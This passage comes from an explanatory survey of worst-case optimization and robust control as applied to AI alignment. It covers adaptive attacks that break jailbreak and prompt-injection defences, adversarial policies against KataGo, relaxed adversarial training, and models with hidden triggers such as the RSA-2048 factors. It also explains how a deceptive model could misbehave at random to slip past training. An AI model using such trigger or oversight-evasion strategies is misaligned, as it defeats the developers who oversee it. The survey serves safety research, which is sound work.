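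The researchers trained 50 policies for each task and compared them with policies trained without an adversary. The adversarially trained policies generally coped better when the robot's mass or friction changed. Without any disturbance, the best of them scored about 7% and 8% higher on the two tasks with two-legged bodies and about 1% lower on two others. All the tests were simulations with two small networks and five simple bodies, and no theorem covers forces that the adversary failed to find.

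Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable and can always prevent the robot from succeeding. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes an adversary that learns faster than the robot as a continuing problem. Later methods add stability conditions from robust control, which require extra tuning. The method in *Taming the Adversary* changes the training objective to a ratio of cost to disturbance, so the adversary gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost grows faster than the disturbance.

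### Does the precedent carry over to large AI systems?

The engineers in these cases had a physical model whose error they could bound and a numerical specification. On the X-29, they could list the frequency at which each sensor, actuator and structural part stopped following its model, and they knew the phase margin had to be 45 degrees. Developers of a large language model have no equation that predicts, within a proven error limit, how a training step will change its behaviour. They also have no agreed number that separates honest conduct from dishonest conduct. Some proposals for safety cases would fill part of this gap with an explicit model of the world.

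Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should nevertheless be central to AI alignment. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware to social governance, and wants researchers to state what they can measure and control at each. He answers two objections that bear on the missing model and specification:

- **Modern AI systems are too large and complex to model.** He replies that engineers developed robust and stochastic control precisely for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can provide useful bounds.
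- **Nobody can specify human values precisely, so a system will exploit the errors.** He replies that this applies to every method based on optimization, and that min-max formulations can take attempts to exploit the specification into account.

The first reply has some support outside AI. In *A Whirlwind Tour of Robust Control*, Matni and Hsu describe methods that estimate a model and its error from data, then give both to a robust controller. The error bounds hold with high probability, so the model doesn't have to come from physics. But such bounds usually assume that the plant has a known form, such as linear equations, and nobody has established a comparable form for a language model's behaviour.

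With the second reply, the difficulty is choosing the uncertainty set. A min-max design protects against a wrong specification only if the set includes the right one. In the maze where the program rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, the designer would have to include "reach the cheese" among the possible goals.

Perrier illustrates his proposal by solving the LQG problem for a toy model in which training steps change the weights linearly and a safety score is a known linear function of the weights plus noise. The solution is optimal if the model is exact, but Doyle found that LQG has no guaranteed margin. The analogy to control engineering is strongest at the lower layers of Perrier's scheme, where engineers already use well-understood controllers to regulate voltage and schedule computing jobs. At the layers that govern learning and values, someone would have to bound the model's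 error before a worst-case guarantee could apply.

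## What changes when the adversary adapts?

A worst-case proof covers every member of the uncertainty set, whoever or whatever picks the member. It can therefore survive an opponent who studies the defence, provided that the opponent stays inside the set. Moving the stock to higher ground limits the warehouse owner's cost to 7, and three kinds of adversary could put that limit to the test:

| Adversary | What happens | Does the limit of 7 hold? |
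|---|---|---|
| The weather | A dry season or a flood comes, whatever the owner decides | Yes |
| A saboteur at the river's sluice gate | The saboteur sees the decision, then chooses whether to flood the bank | Yes |
| A saboteur who can go anywhere | The saboteur sees the stock on higher ground and sets fire to it there | No |

The worst-case limit still holds against an adversary who adapts, such as the saboteur at the sluice gate, because the inner maximization already lets the adversary see the decision before choosing. Guarantees that rely on probabilities do not hold against such an adversary. In the lorry example, with 100 units of nominal weight 1, a capacity of 103 was enough if the errors were independent, but a supplier who makes every unit 0.1 too heavy brings the total to 110.

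When the possibilities themselves can change, the owner can model how a decision shifts them or keep some decisions for later.

### When the decision moves the set

Scarf's shop had a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 30 at every price. For a price *p*, unit cost *c*, mean μ and standard deviation σ, its guaranteed expected profit is (*p* − *c*)μ − σ√(*c*(*p* − *c*)), which is 680 at a price of 10 and a cost of 2. If the owner assumes mean demand stays fixed when choosing the price, the guarantee keeps growing as the price rises, reaching about 1,147 at a price of 15.

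Suppose instead that sales fall by ten for each unit added to the price. At a price of 15, the mean is then 50 and the guarantee is only about 497, even if the shop adjusts its order. The best price is about 10.64, with a guarantee of about 684.

Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, write the general problem as

$$\min_{x}\Big\{f(x)+\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[h(x,\xi)]\Big\}$$

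where *f* is the part of the cost without uncertainty, ξ is the unknown quantity, and the ambiguity set 𝒫(*x*) depends on the decision. For any fixed decision the set is fixed too, so duality still turns the inner maximization into a minimization. Luo and Mehrotra do this for five kinds of set, including moment, divergence and Wasserstein sets.

The problem becomes harder when the solver must also choose the decision *x*. The Wasserstein dual contains λ*r*, the penalty times the radius. If the radius depends on *x*, this term is a product of two unknowns, which usually makes the problem nonconvex. Luo and Mehrotra use global optimization methods for such problems. They also cite a proof that robust linear programs become NP-hard when the uncertainty set depends on the decision, even if the set is polyhedral and the dependence is linear.

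### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The pricing example assumes that the owner knows how customers react. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three co-authors studied developers who don't know this and instead retrain on whatever data arrive after each deployment. They called the setting performative prediction because using the model changes the data that arrive later.

Suppose an app forecasts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long. Suppose also that a forecast of θ minutes leads to an average time of 30 − 0.5θ. If the app starts with a forecast of 22 and is retrained each time on the latest travel times, its forecasts go to 19, 20.5 and 19.75, and approach 20. A forecast of 20 is stable, meaning it is the best forecast for the data it produces. If drivers react three times as strongly and the average is 50 − 1.5θ, 20 is still stable, but the forecasts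 go from 22 to 17, 24.5 and 13.25, and the swings keep growing.

Perdomo and his co-authors proved a general version. Let *m* be the smallest curvature of the loss in the model's weights, and let β be the most its gradient can change per unit of change in the weights or the data. Let ε be the most the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the weights. Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is below *m*/β. For the squared error of the travel forecast, *m* and β are both 2, so the limit is 1. The result requires *m* to be positive, which is rarely true of neural networks, and a stable model need not be the one with the lowest loss.

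### Patrols that an attacker can watch

Drivers who avoid a road mean no harm to the app, but the attacker in a Stackelberg security game does intend harm. The defender commits to a plan first, and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who analysed markets in which one firm moves first. The defender can commit to probabilities of guarding each target, so an attacker who watches for weeks may learn those probabilities but not where the guard will be tonight.

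Suppose one guard protects a main warehouse, where a theft costs 6, and a depot, where it costs 3. A theft fails if the guard is there.

| Plan | What the attacker knows | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the main warehouse | The plan | 3 |
| Guard the main warehouse on 2/3 of nights, at random | The probabilities | 2 |
| The same random plan | The probabilities and tonight's draw | 4 |

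These losses assume an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. A defender who knows what the attacker wants can do better. Suppose a thief values the goods in the main warehouse at 1 and those in the depot at 3. If the guard spends slightly more than a quarter of nights at the main warehouse, the thief prefers the depot, and the defender's expected loss is about 0.75. But if the attacker actually wants to do maximum damage, the expected loss under this plan is 4.5. The plan that limits the expected loss to 2 does so whatever the attacker wants.

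Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on such games in 2007 to randomize checkpoints and dog patrols.

### Deciding after part of the uncertainty is gone

In adjustable robust optimization, which Aharon Ben-Tal and others introduced in 2004, the planner fixes some decisions now and makes the rest after learning part of the unknown:

$$\min_{x,\;y(\cdot)}\;\max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}\;\ell\big(x,\,y(z_1),\,z\big)$$

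Here *z*₁ is the part of *z* that the planner learns in time, and *y* is a rule for responding to it.

Suppose the warehouse supplies two shops and pays 1 for each pallet it sends. Each shop needs between 2 and 8 pallets, and together they never need more than 10. If the owner has to ship before either shop orders, they must send 8 pallets to each to be sure of meeting demand, at a cost of 16. If the first shop's order *d* arrives in time, the owner can send *d* pallets there and 10 − *d* to the second shop, whose order is still unknown. The worst-case cost then falls to 10. Even if late shipping cost 50% more, waiting would still be cheaper in the worst case, at 15 instead of 16.

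Waiting lowers the worst cost because the two demands are linked. Without the joint limit of 10, the second shop might need 8 pallets whatever the first one ordered, and the worst cost would be 16 with or without waiting. Finding the best response rule is NP-hard in general, so planners often consider only rules that are linear in what they have learned, such as sending 10 − *d*. With this restriction, the usual duality steps give a finite program in many problems.

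### Defences that passed their own tests

All these tools need a description of what the adversary can do and a way to compute the worst case. Developers who defend neural networks usually lack at least one of these, so they test the defence against attacks and report how many succeed.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated 13 published defences for image classifiers. Almost all of the original papers had included attacks designed for the defence they proposed, which almost no defence papers did in 2017. The re-evaluation still broke all 13 defences and cut the accuracy of most to that of a baseline model. It used only well-known tools, but no single attack worked on every defence.

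The attackers chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But they chose them before knowing the outcomes, and the developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, while those of the remaining one did not reply. The attackers also used only the alterations that each defence claimed to withstand, so the uncertainty set had not changed. The original tests had missed the worst cases inside it.

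Defences for language models have done no better. They aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful output from a model, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The rate rose from 2% to 96% for one defence that relied on training, and the most resistant filter let through 71% of the attacks.

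One of the 12 had a detector trained with a min-max objective. The researchers also got past this detector and redirected the model to a task of their choice about as well as they could with no defence in place. The inner maximization in training had evidently missed attacks that a different search could find.

Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. On a selected subset of cases, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and did not try to find the most efficient attack, so their success rates apply to a determined opponent. They acknowledge that filters can still block unsophisticated opponents.

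### A Go program that loses to a weak player

The rules of Go fix the set of legal moves, so no opponent can go outside it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself, which ought to expose its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training.

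The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to be much stronger than any human. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

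KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that showed the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program around a transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. The table gives results from both studies. More search makes a program stronger.

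| Program | Adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on the weakness | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on the weakness | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on the weakness | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
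| KataGo after nine rounds | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The ninth-round adversary, which it had not trained against, had used 26% as much computing as KataGo, and the separately trained adversary had used less than 5%. The defences did make attacks harder, since the separately trained adversary stopped working once KataGo searched more deeply.

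Most of the successful adversaries still relied on rings of stones. KataGo's developer said the same of two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online account of these experiments. The programs learned to handle particular rings but not the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily.

KataGo remains formidable in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

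### A larger set, more testing or faster repair

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. Nine rounds of finding attacks and training against them were far from enough, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the training. A fixed set of possible attacks is enough when someone can solve the inner maximization over all of it, as engineers do with the small-gain theorem. In Go, the set has included every possible attack from the start, but there is no reliable way to search it.

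One response is to automate the search for attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) train an attacking model against a varied population of defending models that learn at the same time, because models trained on a limited set of attacks overfit to those attacks. They report that the attacker finds more successful attacks than human testers and that GPT-5.6, which they trained against it, is their most robust model yet against prompt injection. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and the company concedes that "robustness remains far from solved."

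Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. The Go results show why a fixed test is especially weak evidence. The original adversary lost all 50 games against the May 2023 program, which implies with 95% confidence that its win rate was below 6%. That bound was probably correct for the original adversary, but a retrained one won 47% of its games, even though the program searched 128 times as much.

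Repeated adaptive testing is the best evidence available when nobody can compute the worst case. Certificates and fixed tests are also informative, because a certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried, and a defence that fails even a fixed test is certainly weak.

Randomization helps most when an attacker gets few attempts. A thief caught by the guard cannot try again the next night, but a software attacker often can. If a randomized defence stops each attempt with probability 0.9, an attacker with 22 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of getting through at least once.

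The case for fast retraining is that repairs can take far fewer resources than attacks. If the 18-to-1 ratio from the Go experiments also applied to time, and developers noticed every new attack immediately, a program would be exposed to a known attack for about one-nineteenth of the time. But repairs often fail. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests over software flaws in which the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds where the defender had changed the code. These rounds were not independent, because the same attacker continued from round to round and could read the repairs.

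Fast repair is also enough only if the first successful attack does little harm. Losing a game of Go does little harm, but an attack on a system that controls something dangerous may do damage that no repair can undo. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that a moderately resourced attacker can probably exploit every current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. It therefore recommends work on designs that tolerate the failure of a component. The warehouse owner could do the same by splitting the stock between two sites, so that an unforeseen fire at one would destroy only half of it.

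## Which inputs should an AI system be trained to withstand?

For images, researchers settled on the norm ball, a convenient uncertainty set that contains every image within a fixed distance of the original. The limit on colour changes in the CIFAR-10 experiments defines such a ball. People barely notice changes that small, so the correct label stays the same.

Text has no comparable set. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while two prompts with no words in common can express the same request. Checking every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

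For an AI agent, the dangerous input may be a situation that nobody has thought of. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) considers an agent that behaves well in one context but would lie or sabotage code in a related one. The goal is to find the second context before the agent encounters it. According to the post, this will probably be hard to do in a way that still works for very capable models.

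It is also unclear which inputs should count. A model asked to copy out a threatening letter produces one, but this doesn't show how the model would behave on its own. One comment on *Eliciting bad contexts* suggests searching only plausible text, meaning text to which a language model assigns a high enough probability.

### Making the set larger so that the search is easy

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described how verification could help. An adversary looks for an input on which a system behaves badly. The most direct way to prove that no such input exists is to check every possible input. The length of this proof and the difficulty of the adversary's search both grow exponentially with the length of the input.

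A verification method gives the adversary more options than it really has. If the extra options are chosen well, searching for a successful attack becomes easy, and the proof that none exists becomes short. This is a relaxation, like the ones planners use when a robust counterpart is too hard to solve.

A network with a single ReLU unit shows how this works. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

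$$h=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad y=h-x_1$$

Suppose any output *y* above 1.5 is dangerous. Because *y* is convex in the inputs, its maximum over the square of permitted inputs is at a corner. At the corners, *y* is 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the network is safe.

Interval bounds require the least computation of the relaxations. The unit's output *h* lies between 0 and 2, and −*x*₁ lies between −1 and 1, so *y* is at most 3. This calculation lets the adversary set *x*₁ to 1 when computing *h* and to −1 when computing *y*.

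A linear-programming bound keeps the two connected. It replaces the ReLU unit with three inequalities:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge x_1+x_2,\qquad h\le\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+2)$$

The last one is the straight line between the unit's outputs at its smallest and largest inputs. Substituting it into the formula for *y* gives a short certificate:

$$y\;\le\;\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+2)-x_1\;=\;1+\tfrac12(x_2-x_1)\;\le\;2$$

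| Method | What the adversary may choose | Bound on *y* | Proves that *y* is at most 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The inputs | 1 | Yes |
| Linear program | The inputs, and any *h* that satisfies the three inequalities | 2 | No |
| Intervals | The inputs, and any *h* from 0 to 2 | 3 | No |

The network is safe but fails both relaxed tests. The linear program's worst case has *x*₁ = −1, *x*₂ = 1 and *h* = 1, although the real unit outputs 0 for those inputs.

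Relaxations are attractive because exact methods scale badly. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ on/off patterns. The linear program needs only one variable and three inequalities per unit, and interval bounds take little more computation than running the network. But each layer's bounds are computed from the ranges for the layer before it, so they usually get looser with depth.

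Developers can also train a network so that it is easy to verify. In the example, halving *y* lowers the interval bound to 1.5, which is just enough to pass. It also lowers the true maximum to 0.5 and changes the output for every input. Christiano was more hopeful about verifying requirements like this, which a model can meet with room to spare.

The limit of 1.5 was a precise specification, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful from harmless advice. Christiano considered using a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the specification and proving that a faster model agrees with it. The proof would be only as reliable as the overseer model, and checking it might take far more queries to that model than training does.

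### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Christiano also proposed relaxing the search for dangerous situations, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) worked out the idea in detail. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure a trained model pursues the objective its developers trained it on.

The model must always behave acceptably. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful, but deceiving the developers is not. Christiano wanted a definition of acceptability that would not make a hard task much harder, and under which a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average would be good enough. A developer cannot hope for correct answers on every possible input, but might hope that the model never deceives anyone.

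The adversary can describe an input that makes the model misbehave instead of writing it out. Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. Christiano's approach works only if some model can pass the test for every permitted description and the adversary can find a description for which a bad model fails. "An input that contains X" is a reasonable description, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because it assumes the failure, so no model could pass.

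*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* replaces this restriction with probabilities. Let α be a description, and let *x* be an input that the model receives in deployment:

$$\Pr(\text{model misbehaves on }x)\;\approx\;\max_{\alpha}\;\Pr(x\text{ fits }\alpha)\cdot\Pr(\text{model misbehaves on }x\mid x\text{ fits }\alpha)$$

An overseer estimates both probabilities. In the simplest version, the overseer is a person who can consult a copy of the model. The developer then trains the model on its ordinary task and on lowering the overseer's estimate at the same time. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes this training.

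These invented figures are for a model that misbehaves on one input in 10,000:

| Description | Probability that an input fits | Probability of misbehaviour if it fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for help with code | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| A message that gives the year as 2040 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Any input on which the model misbehaves | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Each product is the probability that an input both fits the description and makes the model misbehave, so no product can exceed the average rate of misbehaviour. The description in the last row reaches that rate. If the adversary may use any description, the maximum product is therefore the average rate of misbehaviour, as estimated by the overseer.

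The weighting turns a worst case back into an estimated average. A worst-case rule would reject the model for failing half the time when the year is 2040, however rarely that comes up. That failure adds little to the weighted penalty, even if it would be catastrophic, unless the developer also weights failures by harm. Hubinger notes that the formula could be changed to do this.

Restricting the adversary to narrow descriptions does not restore the worst case either. If the model misbehaves in 1,000 separate situations, each with probability one in a million, the largest product is one in a million, but the total is one in a thousand.

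The adversary is still useful because a good description shows the overseer where to look. The adversary could give the description in the last row for any model, but that description would not help the overseer find the failures.

### A trigger that nobody can write down

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, and nobody has published its factors. Christiano imagined a model that behaves well unless its input contains them. The model can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but finding the pair is far beyond any known computer.

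Ordinary adversarial training cannot catch this model, because even an adversary that understood the model perfectly could not produce the input without factoring the number. Limiting the search to plausible text would not help, since hundreds of unfamiliar digits look as improbable as random ones. But if somebody later publishes the factors, they may appear in the deployed model's input.

An adversary that only has to describe the input can say that it contains two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that such an input will appear during deployment and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave. The risk from such inputs is 0.9%, so a developer who tolerates at most 0.1% would reject the model. The overseer has to estimate the 90% chance by understanding how the model works, because nobody can run the model on the input.

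Real triggers could be simpler. A model that learned to recognize its training period could behave differently once its input includes references to later events. An adversary can make up a date but may not be able to fake a year of news convincingly.

If a model cannot distinguish deployment from training, ordinary testing gives some protection. Suppose it behaved acceptably in all *n* training steps, and that every rate of misbehaviour seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one failure in *m* deployment steps is then

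$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 deployment steps and about 50% over a million. Hubinger points out that the risk is much lower if serious harm requires several failures.

A deceptive model could also misbehave at random, so that its first failure might come after training. If training and deployment have equal numbers of steps, the best rate of misbehaviour gives the model a 50% chance of getting through training unnoticed and then a 50% chance of misbehaving at least once in deployment, so the strategy succeeds a quarter of the time.

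### Can the overseer's estimates be trusted?

The proposal depends on the overseer being calibrated, meaning that events it considers 1% likely happen about 1% of the time. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of past forecasts, but an overseer estimating what a model would do in a situation that has never occurred has no comparable record to check against.

The overseer also relies on advice from a copy of the model it is judging, and if the model is deceptive, the copy may be too. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests using an earlier version that the developers already trust as the adviser instead. If the overseer finds a problem, it searches back through the saved versions for the point where the problem began, and training restarts from just before that point. This works only if no version becomes able to deceive the overseer between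 checks.

As in the optimizer's curse, the model with the lowest estimated probability of misbehaviour may be one whose failures the overseer cannot see. Hubinger still favours checks during training over inspection afterwards when the concern is deception, because inspection tools that work on a deceptive model could be very hard to make. He hopes early checks would stop deception from developing. That depends on the overseer noticing the first signs, since later training would select for models that hide them.

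The hardest condition to meet is that there must be a capable, acceptable model that the overseer can recognize as acceptable and that developers can find without much extra effort. An overseer that is uncertain by default will correctly reject many bad models, but it will also reject good ones it does not understand, just as the interval bound rejected a safe network. Hubinger therefore concludes that the central problem is transparency, the ability to see what a model is computing and why. The post reports no experiments with trained models, so the proposal remains a research plan.

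### Shifting embeddings and activations

An adversary can also get around the RSA puzzle by tampering with the model. If one part of the network checks the factors, the adversary can force that part's output to "correct" and observe how the model behaves. However, forcing a part on can make even a well-behaved model act badly, for example if that part predicts how a hostile opponent would act. A network could also spread the check over so many units that only a large change would trigger it.

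Latent adversarial training uses a version of this idea. The adversary adds small shifts to a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, so the developer does not need to find a prompt that causes the failure. Continuous adversarial training instead shifts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt's tokens. Embeddings, unlike tokens, can change as smoothly as pixels, which makes the search for an attack much faster.

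Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, describe training steps of this kind:

1. Take a harmful request, a desired response such as a refusal, and an undesired response that complies.
2. Shift the request's embeddings in several small steps that make the undesired response more likely, staying within a fixed limit.
3. Update the model's weights to make the desired response more likely than the undesired one for the shifted request.

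CAT, a method that Sophie Xhonneux and others introduced in 2024, also trains on ordinary requests, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything. CAPO, from the same paper, instead penalizes departures from the original model. MixAT, which Csaba Dékány and others proposed in 2025, adds some attacks made of real text and takes about as long to run.

The shifted embeddings usually correspond to no text, so the set contains inputs that no user could type. It also leaves out harmful prompts that are longer or worded very differently, so it is not a relaxation of the set of harmful prompts. The search may also miss the worst shift. Any protection against real prompts therefore has to be shown by testing.

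Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used 40 harmful requests and four kinds of attack, two of which use optimization to search for a successful prompt. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded, with a usefulness score in brackets. The score averages the results of three tests of knowledge and reasoning with the share of 40 harmless requests that the model handled properly.

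| Model | No adversarial training | CAT | CAPO | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.6 (79.9) | 7.5 (76.3) | 22.6 (79.1) | 1.3 (79.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0 (76.1) | 10.0 (75.8) | 44.1 (73.8) | Not tested |
| Llama-2-7B | 11.3 (68.5) | 10.6 (67.0) | 0.0 (64.9) | Not tested |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0 (84.4) | 6.3 (83.6) | Not tested | 3.1 (80.7) |

(The paper prints 79.8 for CAPO's usefulness on Zephyr-7B, but the four scores average 79.1.)

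The gains were large for Zephyr and Mistral, which had little resistance to begin with. CAT made almost no difference to the two Llama models, whose developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. Average usefulness fell by less than 4 points in every case, but some of the damage doesn't show in the average. CAPO stopped every attack on Llama-2, but the share of harmless requests that the model handled fell from 100% to 85%.

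If an attack fails on all 40 requests, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level.

The set of attacks used in training need not include every attack the model will face. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work by Fu, Ding and Wang, who found that training against short adversarial suffixes (strings added to the end of a prompt) can protect against much longer ones. The suffix length that the model can withstand grows with the square of the length used in training.

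### WARDEN: reweighting the attacks

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all minimize an average over the attacked examples, so a few examples with very high losses may have little influence. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, replaces the average with the worst expected loss over a KL ball. For a batch of *B* examples with losses *L*ᵢ, the developer minimizes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)\Big\}$$

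where ε is the radius. This is the KL dual from the discussion of reweighting data, with λ + κ in place of γ. The small constant κ keeps the divisor above zero.

A smaller λ puts more of the weight on high-loss examples. Suppose three examples have a loss of 0 and one has a loss of 2. The high-loss example gets 25% of the weight in a plain average, 33% when λ + κ is 5, and 71% when λ + κ is 1. The developer can learn λ gradually along with the model or solve for its best value on every batch.

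The table compares each method with and without WARDEN. The MixAT row uses the gradual version, and the other rows use the version that solves for λ on every batch.

| Model | Method | Attack success without WARDEN | Attack success with WARDEN | Usefulness without WARDEN | Usefulness with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 | 5.8 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
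| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 79.1 | 64.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.6 | 6.5 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3 | 4.5 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | 80.7 | 83.2 |

The best case is CAPO on Mistral, where attack success halved with no loss of usefulness. On Zephyr, the same combination cut the share of harmless requests the model handled properly from 97.5% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues discuss a smaller drop, to 65% on Llama-3, as the main exception to their results. Some of the other improvements amount to only a few attacks.

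WARDEN is also sensitive to its settings. With CAPO on Mistral, attack success was 20.6% when the developer solved for λ on every batch, 36.9% when λ changed gradually, and 53.6% when λ stayed fixed at 5, which is worse than CAPO without WARDEN. A radius of about 0.1 worked best, and larger radii let a few examples dominate.

Zhang and colleagues report that WARDEN takes about as much compute to run as the methods it builds on. Their experiments took at least 1,162 GPU-hours in total, which is little by the standards of large AI developers.

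Like any reweighting method, WARDEN adds no new cases, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks. They did not test it against attackers who redesigned their attacks around the defence. Such redesigned attacks broke most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues examined.

### Comparing the sets

| Set | What it contains | Can the developer find the worst case? | What it leaves out | Main cost |
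|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Every small change to a recorded input | Approximately, by gradient search | Larger or different changes | Several extra gradient computations per update, and some accuracy |
| Relaxation of a norm ball | The same changes, plus internal values the network cannot produce | Yes | Larger or different changes | Safe networks may fail |
| All plausible text | Any prompt that a language model finds likely enough | No | Improbable triggers, such as the factors of RSA-2048 | A search too large to complete |
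| Descriptions weighted by probability | Any situation that the adversary can describe | Only as well as the overseer can estimate | Failures that the overseer cannot recognize or wrongly considers unlikely | A trustworthy overseer and a model it can understand |
| Shifted embeddings or activations | Small shifts in the model's internal numbers | Approximately, by gradient search | Prompts that differ greatly in length or wording | More refusals of harmless requests |
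| Shifted embeddings with a divergence ball | The same shifts, with more weight on the hardest examples | Yes for the weights, approximately for the shifts | Attacks that the search did not find | Careful tuning, and sometimes many more refusals |

The choice depends partly on how much harm one failure can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that when a few mistakes are acceptable, it might be enough to train with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Developers can keep training the system while people use it, so they only need to limit its average error. When even a few mistakes are unacceptable, the paper proposes seeking stronger guarantees about exploration, for example through methods that find the contexts in which a model would misbehave. Those methods do not yet exist for highly capable models.

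## How much have these frameworks shaped AI alignment proposals?

AI alignment researchers have borrowed from worst-case optimization to very different degrees. Some use its mathematics directly, defining an uncertainty or ambiguity set and solving or bounding the worst case over it. Others keep the idea of an adversary but specify no such set, and some proposals share little more with the field than the phrase "worst case".

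Alignment proposals have only recently begun to use these frameworks directly. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) lists 30 applications, of which two use DRO and only one of those, training on human preferences, concerns alignment. Most of the direct borrowing has happened in that area, but the list is one author's selection and omits cases such as WARDEN's reweighting of attacks and the regret theorems about wrong goals.

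### Robust training on human preferences

Developers commonly adapt a language model to people's wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score each answer. If the first answer scores *t* higher than the second, the probability that a person prefers it is σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to a reference model.

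Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and computes the score from the language model's own probabilities:

$$g_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

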